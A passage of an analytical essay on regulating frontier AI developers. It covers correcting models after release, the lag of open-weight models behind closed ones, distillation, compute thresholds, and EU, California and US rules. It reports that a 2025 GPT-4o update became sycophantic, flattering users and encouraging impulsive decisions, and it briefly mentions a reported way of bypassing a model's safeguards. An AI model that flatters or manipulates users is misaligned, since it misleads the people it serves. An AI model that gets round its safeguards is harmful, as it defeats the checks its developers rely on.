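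Company A's security team finds out from the press. It alerts the company's head of information security, calls an emergency meeting, and uses an existing plan for users who stretch a model's abilities in dangerous ways. The company brings back the hourly limit for everyone except safety-critical customers approved in advance, such as emergency services. It contacts other critical customers about backup systems and informs government agencies and other developers. Over several months, it identifies the culprits and adds further restrictions and tracking, then lifts the limit.

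In this story, the company raised a quota without changing the model, so tests of the model under the old limit could easily have missed the danger. The company could respond without having foreseen either plot, because a cap on prompts slows every agent regardless of its purpose. But the cap also made honest startups' agents nearly useless for months, and it came too late to undo the destabilisation campaign or recover any stolen secrets.

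Anderljung and colleagues propose repeating a light version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, to catch such problems sooner and take new enhancement techniques into account. They recommend another assessment before any large update to a model, but acknowledge that "large" still has to be defined. Company A's new limit suggests that the definition should cover changes to the service as well as to the model. Three months is also a long time by current standards. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had released two successors by 9 November.

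### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI corrected a model after release in April 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version proved sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its usual tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. After users complained, it changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

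OpenAI could correct the model quickly because it controlled the servers the model ran on and still had the earlier version. The correction was also unusually easy because the update was three days old. Few businesses could have come to depend on it, and going back disrupted users very little. The rollback could not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice.

### Reasons to hesitate

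O'Brien and colleagues expect it to become harder to correct problems after a model is released. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many others had built products on them. Once hospitals or power companies rely on a model, shutting it down could cause serious harm, perhaps deaths. Developers can use contracts to reserve the right to withdraw a model and to require customers to keep a backup, but some customers will fail to keep one. Anderljung and colleagues add that developers should generally avoid uses where suddenly withdrawing the model would be too dangerous.

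False alarms make the decision harder. If the thresholds are too low, staff start to ignore the warnings, or the company keeps withdrawing a model unnecessarily. If they are too high, the company may miss a catastrophe. O'Brien and colleagues suggest low thresholds for mild measures, such as filtering outputs, and high ones for shutdown. This is sensible as long as the first sign of trouble is mild.

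Competition also discourages corrections, because a cautious company loses customers to rivals that keep selling. One suggestion is that developers share these losses through a mutual fund, as shipowners do, with rules against free riders. A fund would not help where the harm has already spread. If a user has circulated the design of a pathogen, closing the account will not stop the design from spreading, although further restrictions may stop the next user. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their proposals because the developer cannot enforce restrictions on copies that other people hold.

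### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government forced a far larger correction on Anthropic in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including foreign nationals it employed. Fable 5 was the general product, while only a small number of trusted partners had Mythos 5, which they used for defensive cybersecurity.

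Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the concern, and says the company understands the cause to be a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

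Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison (2026), whose script sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute, logged the first failure at 9:59 that evening. Open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, according to 9to5Mac, and new ones ran on the customer's default model or on Opus 4.8. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software got errors until they switched to another model. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

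The government had asked for a restriction on only some users, but this became a shutdown because Anthropic had not prepared a narrower option. Fortune (2026) reported that the government later let Mythos 5 return, on 26 June, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, who had been without a tool meant for defence for two weeks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that Anthropic had accepted conditions set by the Commerce Secretary. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

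Accounts differ on whether the danger justified these measures. Anthropic says that researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. It also says that when it repeated the exercise, weaker models found the same flaws and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the withdrawal prevented very little, because attackers could have used those other models. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out soon afterwards that the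 government had published neither its order nor its reasons.

The episode supports Shevlane's claim that a government can direct how a developer gives access, but it was hardly the accountable oversight his reply depends on. S&P Global (2026) reported that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and that a Commerce official told Congress no such review was necessary. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

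The two sides also had no agreed threshold, which O'Brien and colleagues had wanted companies to set in advance. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it could be turned into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the June technique would score low on at least the first criterion.

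## Does the spread of models strengthen or defeat the case for rules on developers?

A developer can correct a released model only while it controls every copy, and it often loses that control quickly. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that far more people can misuse a frontier model than build one. At the time, the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, and most people needed rented data-centre hardware to run one, but this soon changed. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

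Models spread fastest through open release. The chip company NVIDIA announced StyleGAN, which generates photorealistic faces, in December 2018 and released it openly in February 2019. Fake social media accounts with StyleGAN faces appeared that same year.

Matching another developer's model can take months or years. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had apparently built Gopher, a stronger model, about seven months later, but did not announce it for another year. Researchers needed about two years to match AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Their version, OpenFold, was free to download, ran faster and needed much less training data.

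A model can also spread against its developer's wishes. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week people had posted them on several websites. Models can also be stolen, and according to the paper, thieves are likely to have more resources as models gain strategic value.

According to the paper, its cases are not necessarily typical and some are harmless. It lists only models that did spread, so the list can't be used to estimate how often models stay contained. Gopher is also a weak example of the danger, because it gave the capability to another rich company, not to criminals.

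### How far open-weight models trail

The best evidence on spread is now how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model was significantly better. When it required the open model to score higher, the estimated lag rose to six months.

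Open-weight models may trail the leading models by more than public test results indicate. They tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot practise on. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The leading companies also do not always release their best models.

On 3 December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the best closed model of 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka used a different index from Epoch's and measured single models, so these figures don't show that Epoch's average has changed.

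A regulator worried about hacking needs to know the lag in hacking specifically, which is longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for Epoch in October, puts it at 6 to 7 months. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) puts it at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. If the lag holds, people will be able to download a model with the hacking ability of September's GPT-6 Astra by about the spring of 2027, and nobody will be able to monitor them or close their accounts.

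### Distillation

Even under structured access, a rival can train on the answers a model gives customers, a technique called distillation. In an early case, after LLaMA leaked, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training it on answers from an OpenAI model to create Alpaca, an imitation of ChatGPT. Later research suggested that Alpaca fell short of the larger model.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of the same practice. The companies have allegedly taken billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and hidden behind resellers known as "transfer stations". The agencies call distillation the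 core of these companies' strategy and say Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation the next day. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report for the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote a spokesperson who called it groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li add that the advisory provided no evidence.

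The advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. According to Epoch's data, those two models came out in August and September 2025, after that period had ended and months after R1 was first released. The advisory might be referring to later versions of DeepSeek's models, which would explain why it names GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not why it says the distillation ended by mid-2025. The inconsistency is a reason to distrust the details more than the whole accusation, since the ministry's reply defended distillation at least as much as it denied the charge.

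The agencies want American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If distillation is central to Chinese progress, these measures could lengthen China's lag behind American developers. They would do little against a rival that could train an equally good model without distillation.

### Early control or none

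Anderljung and colleagues see the speed of this spread as a reason to regulate early, before others have copied a model. They generally value open release, since it makes AI cheaper and lets academics hold companies to account. But for frontier models they suggest an approach similar to that of security researchers, who keep quiet about a flaw until the manufacturer has had time to fix it.

Howard drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that models are just numbers, so someone will obtain them through theft, bribery or blackmail. He thought training one cost about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. Volunteers could also pool their gaming computers, as they had for scientific projects such as Folding@Home, so a government trying to stop them would have to monitor personal computers. Howard preferred to give everyone the models because he believed most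 people would use them to create and protect. He would secure dangerous equipment, such as DNA printers, and require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it.

Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* compares controlling AI to controlling nuclear weapons. Nuclear control took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was somewhat enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power, but the amount needed for any given ability keeps falling.

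Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explained why both sides have a point in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Building the best model in the world costs more each year, so a rule that applies only to developers at the frontier covers few companies. But matching last year's best model gets cheaper, so a rule meant to keep a particular ability from everyone, such as the ability to engineer smallpox, must cover more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs needed ever less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

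Howard is therefore probably right that permanent control would fail, but delaying the spread can still be useful. Toner calls the lag before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do. Governments could use this time to stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for DNA and help power companies improve their security. Toner accepts limited efforts to slow the spread because they lengthen the buffer, and wants better forecasts so that it starts sooner.

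Anderljung had moved in the same direction. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, argues that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks good uses. It urges governments to prepare society in addition to limiting the spread. The 2023 paper had supported such preparation but left it to others.

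Rules on developers are still needed alongside preparation, because defenders can start only when somebody tells them what is coming, and the developer is usually the first who can test for it. Preparation does change the purpose of the rules, since a pre-release test that doesn't permanently keep an ability from spreading is still useful if it gives hospitals six months' notice.

Toner concedes that the six-month buffer could prove too short, or that a new technique could suddenly improve models already in circulation. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users, so even people who install every update promptly would have been exposed.

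The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a dispute over whether open models help defenders as much as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's test agents broke in, and its chief, Clem Delangue, says such systems can fend off millions more attacks. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Hugging Face's experience is weak evidence that hospitals could defend themselves the same way, because Hugging Face employs people who can use an AI model during an attack.

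### What does one more open model add?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues adapted the 2023 paper's test, which judges a capability by what it adds to existing risk, to open models. In their method, the analyst identifies a specific threat, then assesses the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst next looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties. When they applied this method to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped some of these steps, so the research could not show how much risk open models added.

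That was a fair criticism in 2024, and measurements such as AISI's have since supplied some of the missing evidence. But even the Firefox result is incomplete by this standard, because measuring what GLM-5.3 added would also require knowing what a skilled human would charge for the same attacks and how long the work would take.

Each open release expands what people can already do, so the next model with similar abilities adds little and passes the test. Many small increases in capability can therefore add up to a large one without any single release counting as dangerous. A regulator could guard against this by also comparing each model with the tools available at a fixed earlier date.

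### The threshold of 10^26 FLOP

Regulators also need to know, before a model exists, which developers to question. Anderljung and colleagues suggested, as one option, covering any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations. This measure is objective, developers know the figure before training starts, and anyone who can afford that much computation can probably afford to comply.

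A fixed computation threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose, for illustration, that algorithms became three times as efficient every year. An ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, so a developer could build it while staying well below a threshold of 10^26. The paper suggests lowering the threshold by a formula as models improve. At the same rate, it would fall to about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years, less than DeepSeek used for a coding model in June 2024, by Epoch's estimate. To keep covering models with dangerous abilities, the rule would have to cover many more developers, which is consistent with Toner's argument.

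Epoch AI's figures show that computation is now only a loose guide to a model's ability. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24, just over a quarter as much, but scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. It also roughly equalled Grok 4, which used about 86 times as much computation as Kimi, although Epoch labels its estimate for Grok 4 speculative. If Moonshot did distil American models, Kimi's figure also leaves out the computation used to build those models.

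Another gap is that someone could take an open model just below the threshold and train it further until it exceeded the threshold. A possible remedy in the paper is to set minimal requirements for openly releasing models that used a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold.

Sara Hooker, who co-wrote the paper, turned against such thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that the thresholds then in use were shortsighted and likely to fail. Better data and techniques applied after training can improve a model while adding little to the computation counted. If a government must use a threshold, she wanted it to be updated as the field changes and used with other measures of risk. Her criticism is very strong against treating 10^26 operations as the point where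 danger begins, but weaker against using a threshold only to decide whom the regulator questions first.

### What the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the US executive order of June 2026 all focus on developers, but they deal with the paper's three problems very differently.

| | Unexpected capabilities | Deployment safety | Proliferation | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
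| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers must test models and assess their risks | Developers must reduce serious risks and report incidents | Developers must protect models from theft | No exemption from these duties for the riskiest models |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks | They publish their safeguards, and all frontier developers report critical incidents | Large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights | Same duties as for closed models |
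| US order of June 2026 | Government may examine models before release | Unclear while the framework is secret | Review can delay release | Reportedly outside the framework so far |

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the paper's figure. Kimi K2.5 falls below even that, although the European Commission can designate a model on other grounds. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anderljung was a vice-chair in the group that drafted its chapter on safety and security, which helps explain why the Code resembles the 2023 paper. The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download. This puts the added-risk test into practice, so every strong open release relaxes the security rules for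 less capable closed models.

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, uses the 10^26 figure and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It thus combines model and company thresholds, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan's reasoning would suggest. The law also protects whistleblowers, but it relies on disclosure and gives the state no power to approve or refuse a release, so a developer could describe its risks honestly and publish the weights the same day.

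The June 2026 order disclaims any licensing requirement and asks companies for access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Conner regards the framework that followed as licensing in practice. It reviews certain closed models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reports that it does not so far cover open ones. For anyone worried about proliferation, these priorities are backwards, because closed models are the ones a company can still withdraw. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated banning open models over the summer but decided against it.

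Congress had passed none of its three main proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Requiring approval before release would do the most to limit proliferation, because the developer may still hold the only copy at that point. The requirement would bind Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, but Americans could still download the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro,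 whose weights Moonshot published in November.
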